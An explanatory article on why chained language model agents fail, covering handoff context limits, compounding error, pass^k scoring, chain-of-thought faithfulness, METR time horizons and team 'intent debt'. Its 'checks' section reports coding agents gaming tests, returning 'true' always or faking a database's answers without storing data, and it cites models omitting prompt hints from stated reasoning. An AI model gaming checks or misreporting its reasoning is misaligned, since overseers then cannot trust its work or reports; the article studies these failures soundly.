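# Reliability and explainability limits of chained language model agents

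## What chained agents are, and what reliable and explainable mean

Chained language model agents are AI systems in which two or more agents, or many steps of one agent, build on earlier output. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. By itself, it answers a prompt and stops. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model selects an action, such as a web search or a calculation, and ordinary software, called a tool, carries it out. The model then uses the result to select the next action, until it produces a final answer. Businesses use chained agents to write code, handle customer requests and compile research. How far businesses can rely on them depends on how often the whole chain gets things right, and on whether anyone can explain what happened when it doesn't.

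*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop formally. At step t the agent has a history h_t, which starts as the task description. The model uses this history to choose an action, a_t = π(h_t). The environment returns an observation o_t, and the software appends the action and observation to the history for the next step. Each choice therefore depends on the history and the model's training, so a fact in neither can't affect it, even if the agent could easily have looked it up.

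### One report, four agents

CrewAI is a popular framework for building teams of agents. Its guide *Sequential Processes* describes a researcher, a data analyst and a writer who work in that order to produce a report. We can add a reviewer at the end and have the four agents write about an invented company that makes pumps. The company's annual report lists revenue of $400 million last year and $440 million this year. According to a footnote, $60 million of this year's revenue came from a business the company bought in January.

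The order of the four agents is fixed in code. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would call that part a workflow, and reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. Each of the four does so within its own job. The researcher, for instance, may begin with a plan to read the annual report first, then the quarterly statements, then the trade press. A plan is the set of steps an agent has laid out and not yet taken. A written plan is text that the model can revise after any result, such as finding that the quarterly statements are behind a paywall. Some agents write no plan and state only their next action.

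Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that saves its plan to a separate memory at the start, because the software cuts off any text beyond 200,000 tokens (word fragments), which could include the plan. The lead agent then sends out helper agents, reads their findings, and either revises its strategy or stops.

That limit applies to the agent's context, which is all the text a model can read when it produces its next output. An agent's context boundary separates what it can read at a given step from what it cannot. The boundary usually matters most at a handoff, where one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Suppose each agent in the pump chain gets its own instructions and the previous agent's output.

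| Agent | Can read | Cannot read | Hands on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The request; every page its searches return | Pages it never opened | Two pages of notes |
| Analyst | The notes; its own calculations | The annual report; anything the notes omit | Growth rates and ratios |
| Writer | The analysis | The notes; the annual report | A draft |
| Reviewer | The draft; the original request | The analysis, the notes and the annual report | Approval or corrections |

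Now the researcher reads the footnote but leaves it out of the notes. The analyst computes growth of 10%, which is correct for the numbers in the notes. The writer reports strong sales. The reviewer approves the draft because it is clear and its figures are consistent. But without the purchase, sales fell 5%, from $400 million to $380 million. The analyst, writer and reviewer made no mistakes on the text they had.

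How much text crosses a handoff is a design choice that varies among current products. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude agent software describes subagents that by default start without the parent's conversation. They receive only the text of one prompt from the parent and return only their final message. A variant, the fork, copies the whole conversation so far. In OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the next agent sees the entire earlier conversation unless the developer adds a filter. In CrewAI's *Tasks*, each task's output goes to the next task, and the developer can name other tasks whose output should be included. With that setting, the pump chain's writer could get the notes as well as the analysis, but not the footnote, which the notes lack.

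OpenAI uses the word handoff more narrowly, to mean that a specialist takes over the conversation. Its *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this with a manager that calls specialists as tools and stays responsible for the final answer. Such a manager is an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their results. Text has to pass between agents in both arrangements. According to Kim and colleagues, the drawback is that a team has to compress into messages what a single agent would keep in one running history.

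A developer can add a check at the handoff. In CrewAI, a checking function receives the finished output, and if it rejects the output, the agent tries again, by default up to three times. Such a check would catch notes with no revenue figure, but it would pass notes with a missing footnote unless the developer wrote it to compare the notes with the annual report.

### Success over many steps and over many runs

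In the simplest model, a chain has n steps, each of which succeeds with probability p independently of the others. The probability that all of them succeed is p^n. With p = 0.95 and n = 10, this is about 0.60, so a ten-step chain fails about 40% of the time even though each step fails only 5% of the time. For a ten-step chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99% of the time.

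The formula assumes that every step matters, that no later step repairs an earlier one, and that failures are independent. The third assumption does not hold for the pump report, where one omission spoiled every later step. The second would not have held if a reviewer had been able to open the annual report. The result also depends on what counts as a step. Four agents at 95% each give 81%, while forty tool calls at 95% each give 13%, and the formula does not determine which unit is right. It is best used as a baseline for comparison with measurements on long tasks.

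An agent given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. The older score for repeated attempts, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. A newer score, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, introduced pass^k because a customer service agent has to get the same request right every time. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

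Agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they solve each task. For example, two agents might both succeed on 75% of attempts, but Agent A always solves the same three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest, while Agent B solves every task three times in four.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 75% | 75% |
| pass^5 | 75% | 24% |
| pass@5 | 75% | 99.9% |

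B has a 0.75^5 = 0.237 probability of succeeding on all five attempts and a 1 − 0.25^5 = 0.999 probability of succeeding on at least one. Repetition doesn't change A's results, because p is 1 on some tasks and 0 on the others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when success varies with some condition the attempts share, such as the task, pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate raised to the power k. The paper treats a large gap between the two as a warning that repeated runs are not independent draws at a single rate. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example with the same 75% success rate, in which pass^k is 42% for three attempts and approaches zero by the tenth. That example applies to an agent like B, while pass^k for an agent like A would stay at 75%.

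Evaluators don't know p and have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, *τ-bench* estimates pass^k as the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. With three successes in four runs, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.5. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.75 would give 0.56, and this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

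Which agent is better depends on whether a test can check the answers. Where one can, as is often the case with code, B will solve nearly every task with a few retries. Where no such test exists, A is safer, provided its users know which quarter of the tasks not to give it, and an average score doesn't show them that. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks in general have this problem, because accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

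Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, as distinct from its average success rate. Researchers differ on how far to separate the two. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures the share of tasks that an agent solves in every run, so an agent that always fails scores zero. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency separately from success, so the same agent counts as perfectly consistent. Readers therefore need the success rate to interpret any reliability figure.

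### Three things people call an explanation

A team that says it can explain its agents may mean that it can describe their design, reconstruct a run, or identify the model's actual reasons for a choice. Each claim requires different evidence, and a team can have evidence for one but not the others.

A description of the design states what each agent reads, which tools it has and when it replans. For the pump chain, most of that description is the table of what each agent can read. The builders can write it before the first run, and they would have seen from it that the reviewer had no way to notice a missing footnote. Anthropic's guide to building agents advises developers to show an agent's planning steps explicitly. It also warns that frameworks can hide the underlying prompts and responses, and that wrong assumptions about what happens inside them are a common source of customer error.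 This advice comes from a vendor's work with dozens of teams, and the guide gives no measurements to support it, but the check it implies takes little effort.

To reconstruct a run, you need a trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Anthropic's guide to evaluation distinguishes the trace from the outcome. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, that message is part of the trace, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. When users complained that its research system missed obvious information, Anthropic could not tell whether the cause was poor search queries, poor sources or failing tools until it recorded full traces. OpenAI's *Trace grading* recommends scoring traces across many runs for much the same reason.

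Older explanation methods, which rank the inputs that most influenced a single prediction, are little help with chained agents. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found that these rankings were stable for one-shot predictions (a rank correlation of 0.86), but that the methods could not reliably diagnose failures in an agent's run.

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, offer a more exact way to read a trace. Their method splits the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent's next action treats each requirement as settled, and whether the trace holds evidence for it in the agent's own notes or in a tool's output. Every entry marked as settled must point to a place in the trace. Four of the eight possible combinations are mismatches. In one, the agent acts as though the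 requirement were settled without any evidence. In the other three, it leaves the requirement open despite one or both kinds of evidence. If the request for the pump report had asked about acquisitions, the footnote would appear as evidence that a tool returned but no later action used. If the request had not asked about them, the method would have no requirement to check. Vineis and colleagues also state that the method does not judge whether the final answer is correct.

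The trace shows that the researcher dropped the footnote, but it is harder to tell why. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain-of-thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for treating that text as the reason for the answer. Suppose the researcher's reasoning reads "the footnote is immaterial, so the notes can omit it." The stated step must be causally relevant, so replacing it with its opposite should put the footnote back in. The choice must depend on the stated reasoning, not on something else, such as an instruction to keep the notes to two pages. The account must be complete, so it has to mention the page limit if the limit mattered. The reasoning must also be sound, and here it is not, since $60 million is about 14% of revenue. This last condition fits awkwardly with the others,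 because Barez and colleagues call all four jointly necessary yet grant that a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning faithfully.

Models often fail the completeness condition. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues review, researchers put an answer in the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that such tests confuse an unfaithful account with an incomplete one. Any explanation in words leaves out detail, and an account could let an outsider predict the model's answer without listing every cue in the prompt. This is a fair objection to the label "unfaithful", but it is less helpful to someone looking for the cause of a fault, because the account may have omitted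 the cue that caused it. An account's readability also doesn't show whether it explains the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) highlights work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model goes on producing steps long after it has settled on its answer.

A team can make most repairs without knowing the model's reasons. To fix the pump report, it needs to know that the reviewer never sees the annual report, and that the footnote was in what the researcher read but not in its notes. The team can learn the first from the design and the second from the trace.

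### Fragility

A chain is fragile when it accumulates faults that are hard to foresee, locate and repair. Fragility is different from a low success rate. A chain that always fails on the same known 40% of its tasks is poor but not fragile, but one that succeeds 95% of the time may be fragile if each new failure takes a week to find and the fix breaks something else.

A team can measure each part of the definition. It can measure foresight by the share of faults that users find before its own tests do, and location by the typical time from a complaint to identifying the agent and step at fault. It can measure repair by the share of fixes that break a task the chain used to pass, which requires rerunning a fixed set of old tasks after every change. It can measure the stock itself by the number of known faults still open, relative to the amount of work the chain does. If these figures rise from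 one release to the next, fragility is building up. Anthropic reports from experience that teams without systematic tests catch problems only in live use, "where fixing one failure creates others", and that small changes to a lead agent can alter its subagents' behaviour unpredictably.

Raw fault counts are misleading, since a team that starts recording traces will find more faults in its first month just because it has begun to look. Robustness tests measure a related property. Princeton University's *Methodology* divides an agent's accuracy under a disturbance, such as a failing tool or a reworded instruction, by its normal accuracy. This ratio describes a system at one point in time, but fragility is a trend, so the ratio would count as evidence only if it fell over successive releases. To test whether poor explanation causes the trend, one would compare teams that can describe their designs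 and reconstruct their runs with teams that can't. The teams would need to do similar work and use the same model, because a new model can remove old faults and introduce new ones in the week it arrives.

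## Four views on what limits chained agents

The team that runs the pump chain could spend its next month testing how consistent each agent is, switching to a newer model, writing more automatic checks, or working out why the chain is designed the way it is. The best choice depends on what limits chained agents. Researchers and builders give four main answers, which partly overlap.

### Reliability lags behind capability

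In *New Paper*, a blog post about their Princeton research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that reliability is separate from capability and improves more slowly. A better model fails less often, but its remaining failures can be just as hard to predict. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that, given the same refund request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice.

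Rabanser and colleagues agree that a capable enough model would be reliable without separate work, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. They consider this nearly useless in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder tests. For unattended work in high-stakes settings, they think reliability stops being an issue only at success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% (three to five "nines"). A company that handles 100,000 refunds a year would get 1,000 wrong at 99%, 100 at 99.9% and one at 99.999%. If failures are independent, each agent in a chain of four would have to succeed about 99.975% of the time for the chain to reach 99.9%.

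They also expect each nine to be about as hard to gain as the one before. Going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%, although it prevents only a tenth as many failures. They do not think language model agents are on track to get there. Both the range and the equal difficulty are judgements, and the post gives no measurements for them.

An agent doesn't need to be as reliable when a person checks its output. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because its user can reject bad suggestions. It would be unacceptable if nobody checked its work before it took effect.

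If this view is correct, accuracy should keep rising faster than consistency with each generation of models, except where developers work on consistency directly. The team's online dashboard, Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, suggests that size alone may not help because larger models have more ways to solve a task, which increases the variation between runs. If the view holds, agents should also spread quickly where people review their work and slowly where nobody does. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the gap between accuracy and consistency helps explain why agents have had only gradual economic effects, though they acknowledge other causes of slow adoption.

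### Better models will handle longer tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes its score on a short test. But it increases the number of steps the model can take before a mistake becomes more likely than not from about 69 to about 690, if the error rate stays constant and the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only for illustration and say that real models depart from both.

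They also separate planning from execution, which is carrying out the plan. They gave each model the plan and all the facts, and asked it only to look up numbers and keep a running total. Models still made more and more mistakes as the task went on, which poor planning can't explain. Among the models of 2025, GPT-5 could carry out over 2,100 steps in a single turn when it reasoned first, and Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432. DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. On this account, an analyst agent that knows the right formula but makes a mistake on its fortieth calculation needs a better model rather than a better plan.

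The best-known evidence from more realistic work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the task length at which each model would succeed half the time. Fox says in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that this 50% horizon doubles around every seven months. The chart for 80% success has the same exponential shape, but with shorter tasks.

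Forecasters have underestimated the trend. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, it had risen from about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, to about 12, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

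It is easier to establish how fast time horizons are growing than how long they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found from 228 tasks and 26 models that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

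In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported further gains in METR's evaluations of public models, and growing difficulty in measuring them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. An orchestrator has to decide how to divide a task and when the results are good enough, and these decisions seem closer to judgement than to work a program can score. The trend may therefore be a better guide to how well an orchestrator's agents perform than to how well the orchestrator itself does.

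People who expect the trend to carry over to reliable work predict that horizons at every success rate will lengthen together. METR expects this too, because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. It does not report a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, all very short. Even then, a few broken tasks could distort the result. If this view is correct, replacing an old model with a new one should fix many of a chain's failures without any change to the chain's design.

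### Checks can take the place of understanding

Some builders think a chain of unreliable agents can be reliable if something checks their output, and that nobody then needs to understand each agent. StrongDM, which builds security infrastructure, applies this idea to software development. Its two rules are that people must not write code and must not review it (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). Willison (2026), a programmer who saw a demonstration, describes this approach with Dan Shapiro's term "Dark Factory", which comes from factories where robots work with the lights off.

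At StrongDM, agents write code from a specification and a set of scenarios, each describing something a user wants to do from start to finish. The agents run and revise the code without human review. At first they cheated on narrow tests, for example by writing code that always returned "true". In response, McCarthy's team often kept scenarios outside the codebase, so that agents could not rewrite them to match the code, and had a language model judge many of the results. The team now measures "satisfaction", the fraction of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user. It also built copies of services such as Slack and Jira, and can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them.

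McCarthy reports that when earlier models worked on a product repeatedly, errors accumulated until it collapsed. From October 2024, with a new version of Claude 3.5, long runs began to "compound correctness rather than error". The formula p^n does not account for repairs. Extra steps can raise the chance of success if a check finds the errors and an agent can fix them.

Mechanical Orchard's *The Software Dark Factory* defends the same approach for modernising old systems, provided the builders correctly define what they want and how they will prove they got it. Both companies are describing their own methods. McCarthy's account is evidence that a company works this way, but it gives no failure rates for the software.

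It can be hard to prove that software does what you want. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica, in which a coding agent made a simple database about six times faster. The database passed its tests but had stopped storing data. The agent had found a pattern in the test data and written code that calculated each expected answer. Nobody had written down that the database must store whatever users give it, which Stoica and colleagues call the requirement gap. The tests also used predictable values that real users would not, which they call the model gap. Hiding test scenarios from the agents makes cheating harder, but it doesn't supply a missing requirement.

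Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects on legal grounds that removing human review changes how we assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation is not ready for that change.

If the builders are right, the number of faults that reach users should depend on the quality of the checks and hardly at all on whether anyone has read the code. Code that no one has read should also be no harder to repair, since agents can keep rewriting it until it passes the test scenarios.

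### A team has to be able to explain its agents

Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, describes a student team that built software quickly until about the eighth week of a course, when simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

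Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, draws on Peter Naur's idea that a program includes both its source code and its developers' theory of what it does, how it carries out their intentions and how they can change it. Software teams have long used "technical debt" to mean the extra work that shortcuts in code create later. Storey adds two other kinds of debt.

| Debt | Where it builds up | What the team lacks | Example in the pump chain |
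|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Code | A design that is easy to change | The agents' instructions repeat the same rules in different words |
| Cognitive | People | A shared understanding of how the system works | Nobody remembers that the reviewer can't open the annual report |
| Intent | Documents, tests and other records | Written goals, limits and reasons | Nobody recorded why the notes are limited to two pages |

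A team's members need to know enough between them to change the system safely, though no one person has to understand all of it. A developer who writes code by hand learns at least partly how it works, but one who accepts an agent's code may not. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave on "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt AI output with little scrutiny. Shaw and Nave found that this raises people's confidence even when the AI is wrong, so a team can lose its understanding without noticing.

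Other researchers use "cognitive debt" to mean a decline in one person's mental engagement or skills, which is a different claim and needs different evidence. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) separates the two meanings and notes that studies of how well people understand particular pieces of software are still rare.

Several readers objected that good specifications, reviews and tests already prevent this loss. In a follow-up post in February 2026, Storey agreed in principle but said that AI makes new code so easy to produce that even disciplined teams have to deliberately hold back if their understanding is to keep up. In an earlier post, Storey suggested requiring at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships.

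Osmani (2026), in *The Intent Debt*, thinks that teams can reduce cognitive debt fairly easily because an agent can read the code and explain it to them. Intent debt is harder to reduce because an agent can only guess at a reason that nobody recorded. Osmani's example is a 300-millisecond delay in a program, which could be a deliberate design decision, the result of a test or a number someone typed once. An agent asked about the delay will invent a reason and state it confidently. New employees learn such reasons from colleagues over time, but an agent starts most sessions without them, so each gap causes problems again in every session of every agent the team runs.

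Storey is warier of AI-written explanations, because they can give a team the appearance of understanding without the work of building it. In *Our Mental Models Cannot Be Outsourced*, sysid makes a similar point about code review. The author and the reviewer normally both learn something from a review, but no human learns anything when one agent reviews another's code.

Storey and Osmani write about software that agents produce, which people can read at their own pace. LaPosta (2026), in *Conflict as Telemetry for Illegible AI*, applies a similar argument to agents that carry out a company's work. The danger there is "Decision Fog", when a team cannot reconstruct how it reached a decision. LaPosta proposes treating repeated disputes over the same workflow, such as reversals, rework and blame, as an early sign of this. The team then maps the chain of decisions across people, models and tools,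 looks for steps that nobody can explain or nobody owns, and updates its tests and escalation rules. If the time it takes to explain an incident hasn't changed after two rounds, the team changes the scope of the workflow. LaPosta offers no data on whether this works.

If these writers are right, teams without a shared account of their system should take longer to explain and reverse bad decisions, and the changes those teams make should have more unexpected effects, even when their tests pass.

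### Where the views are compatible

The expectation that each nine is as hard as the last is compatible with METR's exponential trend. In the simple model where every step has the same error rate, cutting that rate to a tenth lets agents complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, or adds about one nine on a task of fixed length. So if each nine takes the same time to gain, the length of tasks agents can complete grows exponentially.

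If the doubling time is seven months, a tenfold gain takes about 23 months. A task that agents now complete 90% of the time would reach 99.9% in just under four years and 99.999% in just under eight. With the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives, these times fall to about two years and about four and a half. These rough estimates hold only if the trend continues and applies at high success rates, where METR has not measured it. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that agents will get that far without work aimed at reliability itself.

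Automatic checks could also satisfy Rabanser and colleagues' standard, since customers care about the success rate of the whole system, including its checks. The builders would have to demonstrate that rate. To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a team needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. For 99.999%, it needs about 300,000. At 3,000 scenarios an hour, the first test would take one hour and the second about four days. But the runs have to be independent and resemble real use. Stoica's database, for example, could have passed any number of runs on the same predictable data.

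McCarthy and Storey disagree about whether a person needs to understand the code, but both want a written account of what the code is for. StrongDM's scenarios describe what users should be able to do, and Storey counts tests that capture a system's purpose among the records that reduce intent debt. In a later post, Willison takes a middle position. If code only fetches data and displays it, a developer can guess how it works and glance over it to be sure. But if the core of an application becomes a black box, developers can no longer reason about it confidently, and planning new features gets harder. A team could accept this and leave the simple parts unread, but someone would still have to understand the system well enough to decide which parts are simple.

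Better models would make this division of labour easier, because they should make fewer mistakes in the parts nobody reads. If Osmani is right, they still could not recover a reason that nobody wrote down.

### The questions that divide them

The remaining disagreements depend on eight factual questions.

1. How does the chance of failure grow as a task gets longer? The tenfold gains that Sinha and colleagues calculate would shrink if agents make more errors the longer they work.
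2. Why does the same agent give different results on the same task? Engineers may be able to remove variation that comes from the way servers run a model. Variation that comes from having more ways to solve a task could increase as models improve.
3. Has reliability stopped improving? Rabanser and colleagues report small gains over two years of releases, whereas METR expects horizons at high success rates to lengthen along with the rest.
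4. Do chained agents enlarge or correct each other's errors? McCarthy reports correction, but in a setting with extensive checks.
5. What is lost where an agent's context ends? A newer model in the pump chain's reviewer still couldn't read a footnote that never reached it, so failures of this kind would limit what better models can do.
6. How far can checks make up for unreliable steps? The case for unread software requires checks that catch errors nobody listed in advance.
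7. Can anyone find out why an agent failed? LaPosta's procedure depends on tracing a decision to its source. A team that simply has agents rewrite faulty code may be able to manage without knowing the cause.
8. Do teams that cannot explain their agents build up fragility? Storey and Osmani expect them to, and builders of unread software expect good scenarios to prevent it.

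## How the chance of failure grows as a task gets longer

In March 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" at a New York University debate. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the tokens before it. LeCun argued that each token has some chance e of making the answer incorrect, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1%, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts.

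This is the p^n formula with tokens as the steps. Like Sinha and colleagues' calculation, it assumes that errors occur independently at a constant rate and that the agent never corrects them. Real agents may get worse as a run goes on, or they may read an error message and try again.

If both assumptions hold, we can work out how long a task an agent can manage. Let p be the chance of getting one step right, and H the number of steps at which the success rate has dropped to s. Then p^H = s. Taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

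H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s = 0.5, this gives 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. When errors are rare, H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles H, the task length. Each further doubling requires a smaller gain in per-step accuracy. Going from 64 steps to 128 requires a rise from 98.9% to 99.5%, and going from 128 to 256 requires a rise to 99.7%.

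Under the same formula, requiring a higher success rate greatly shortens the tasks an agent can handle. At p = 0.999, an agent can complete 693 steps with a 50% success rate, 223 with 80% and only ten with 99%.

### Sums with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues could check whether the error rate is constant because their running-total task is so simple that a model can fail only by slipping up. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives one or more words and reports the new total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, a model that receives "apple" and then "chair" on the first two turns should report 12 and then −18.

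They scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. A model that reports 15 for "apple" and then −15 after "chair" has made one mistake. Without this rule, one early mistake would make every later turn count as a new mistake.

The first experiment used seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They received one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which does not fit a nearly perfect start. Accuracy per turn fell as the run went on, so LeCun's first assumption failed even on this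 task.

Accuracy could have declined because the history was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer was correct, any decline had to come from length. If accuracy fell further as they added more errors, the errors were responsible, because the length had not changed.

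Both effects appeared. The second, self-conditioning, is a model's tendency to make more mistakes after reading its own earlier mistakes. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 when given a history free of errors, so size had largely solved the problem of length. But self-conditioning remained, and their accuracy still dropped as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to produce the most likely next token, and after a page of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely.

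Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3's thinking models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The training may have made the models favor correct answers over likely continuations. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help by making the model work on each turn afresh. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues showed the effect disappearing in only one model family, but their result suggests that self-conditioning is a smaller problem for agents built on current reasoning models than for agents from early 2025.

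They also tried two fixes that need no new training. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped Gemma3 12B considerably, but this works because a running sum needs only the last total. The analyst in the pump chain would still need last year's revenue, even if it could discard its old calculations. Asking models to recheck their earlier work had mixed results. Gemma3 models improved at first and then ran out of context sooner, while Qwen3's thinking models sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck.

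Self-conditioning is harder to identify in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues went through failed runs that other researchers had annotated and looked for agents that kept repeating or building on earlier errors. They found behaviour resembling self-conditioning in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These figures are based on judgements made by hand and cover only failed runs, so they leave out agents that made the same errors and recovered.

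A last experiment put all the words in a single turn and searched for the longest list that each model could add up at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the horizon formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,750 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in 540. These figures show where models stood in 2025. An agent with a calculator should never do this addition itself, and Sinha and colleagues call progress on the task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

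Their scoring also builds in LeCun's second assumption, because a run with one wrong total counts as a failure even if the model corrects itself on the next turn.

### A half-life for agents

In METR's tasks, an agent writes and debugs software over many steps. METR scores the finished work, so mistakes that the agent fixes along the way do not lower its score. METR also measures the length of each task by how long it takes a human, so it can plot success rate against task length.

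The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple explanation for those plots in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). It comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. A hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard rate is constant for each minute that the task would take a human. Success then decays like a radioactive element, and an agent's 50% time horizon, T50, is its half-life:

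success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t / T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The result is the same whether we divide an hour's work into six parts or sixty, so we don't have to decide what counts as a step.

A constant hazard rate also fixes the ratios between time horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon 1/7, the 99% horizon 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon 1/700. If horizons double every seven months, agents should reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about one year after they reach 50%, 99% after about four years and 99.9% after about six.

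Ord had some support for a constant hazard rate. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, from which a constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close enough given the noise in the data. METR fits a log-logistic curve, which is S-shaped and has two adjustable numbers. Ord's curve has only one and seemed to fit about as well, though Ord called the evidence suggestive and asked for a formal test.

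People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts. They completed about half of METR's 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard rate would have them completing 6% of six-hour tasks and 0.4% of 12-hour tasks. Their success rate at 12 hours was still above 20%. (Ord gives the 12-hour prediction as 6.25%, but that is the six-hour figure, so the gap is wider than the essay suggests.) Perhaps people are better at repairing their mistakes. But Ord also pointed out that the curve pools people of different abilities. Even if each person had a constant hazard rate, the pooled curve would fall more slowly than a constant rate predicts, because stronger people make up a growing share of those still succeeding.

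### Hazard rates that fall

Gus Hamilton made a more formal comparison in January 2026, and it changed Ord's mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains that Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the next simplest model in survival analysis:

success on a task of length t = 0.5^((t / T50)^k)

The extra number k determines how the hazard rate changes over the course of a task. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the formula is the same as before. If k is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for a machine that wears out. If k is below 1, the rate falls. Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models, and the estimate for humans was about 0.37. At k = 0.6, an agent's hazard rate ten hours into a task is 40% of its rate one hour in.

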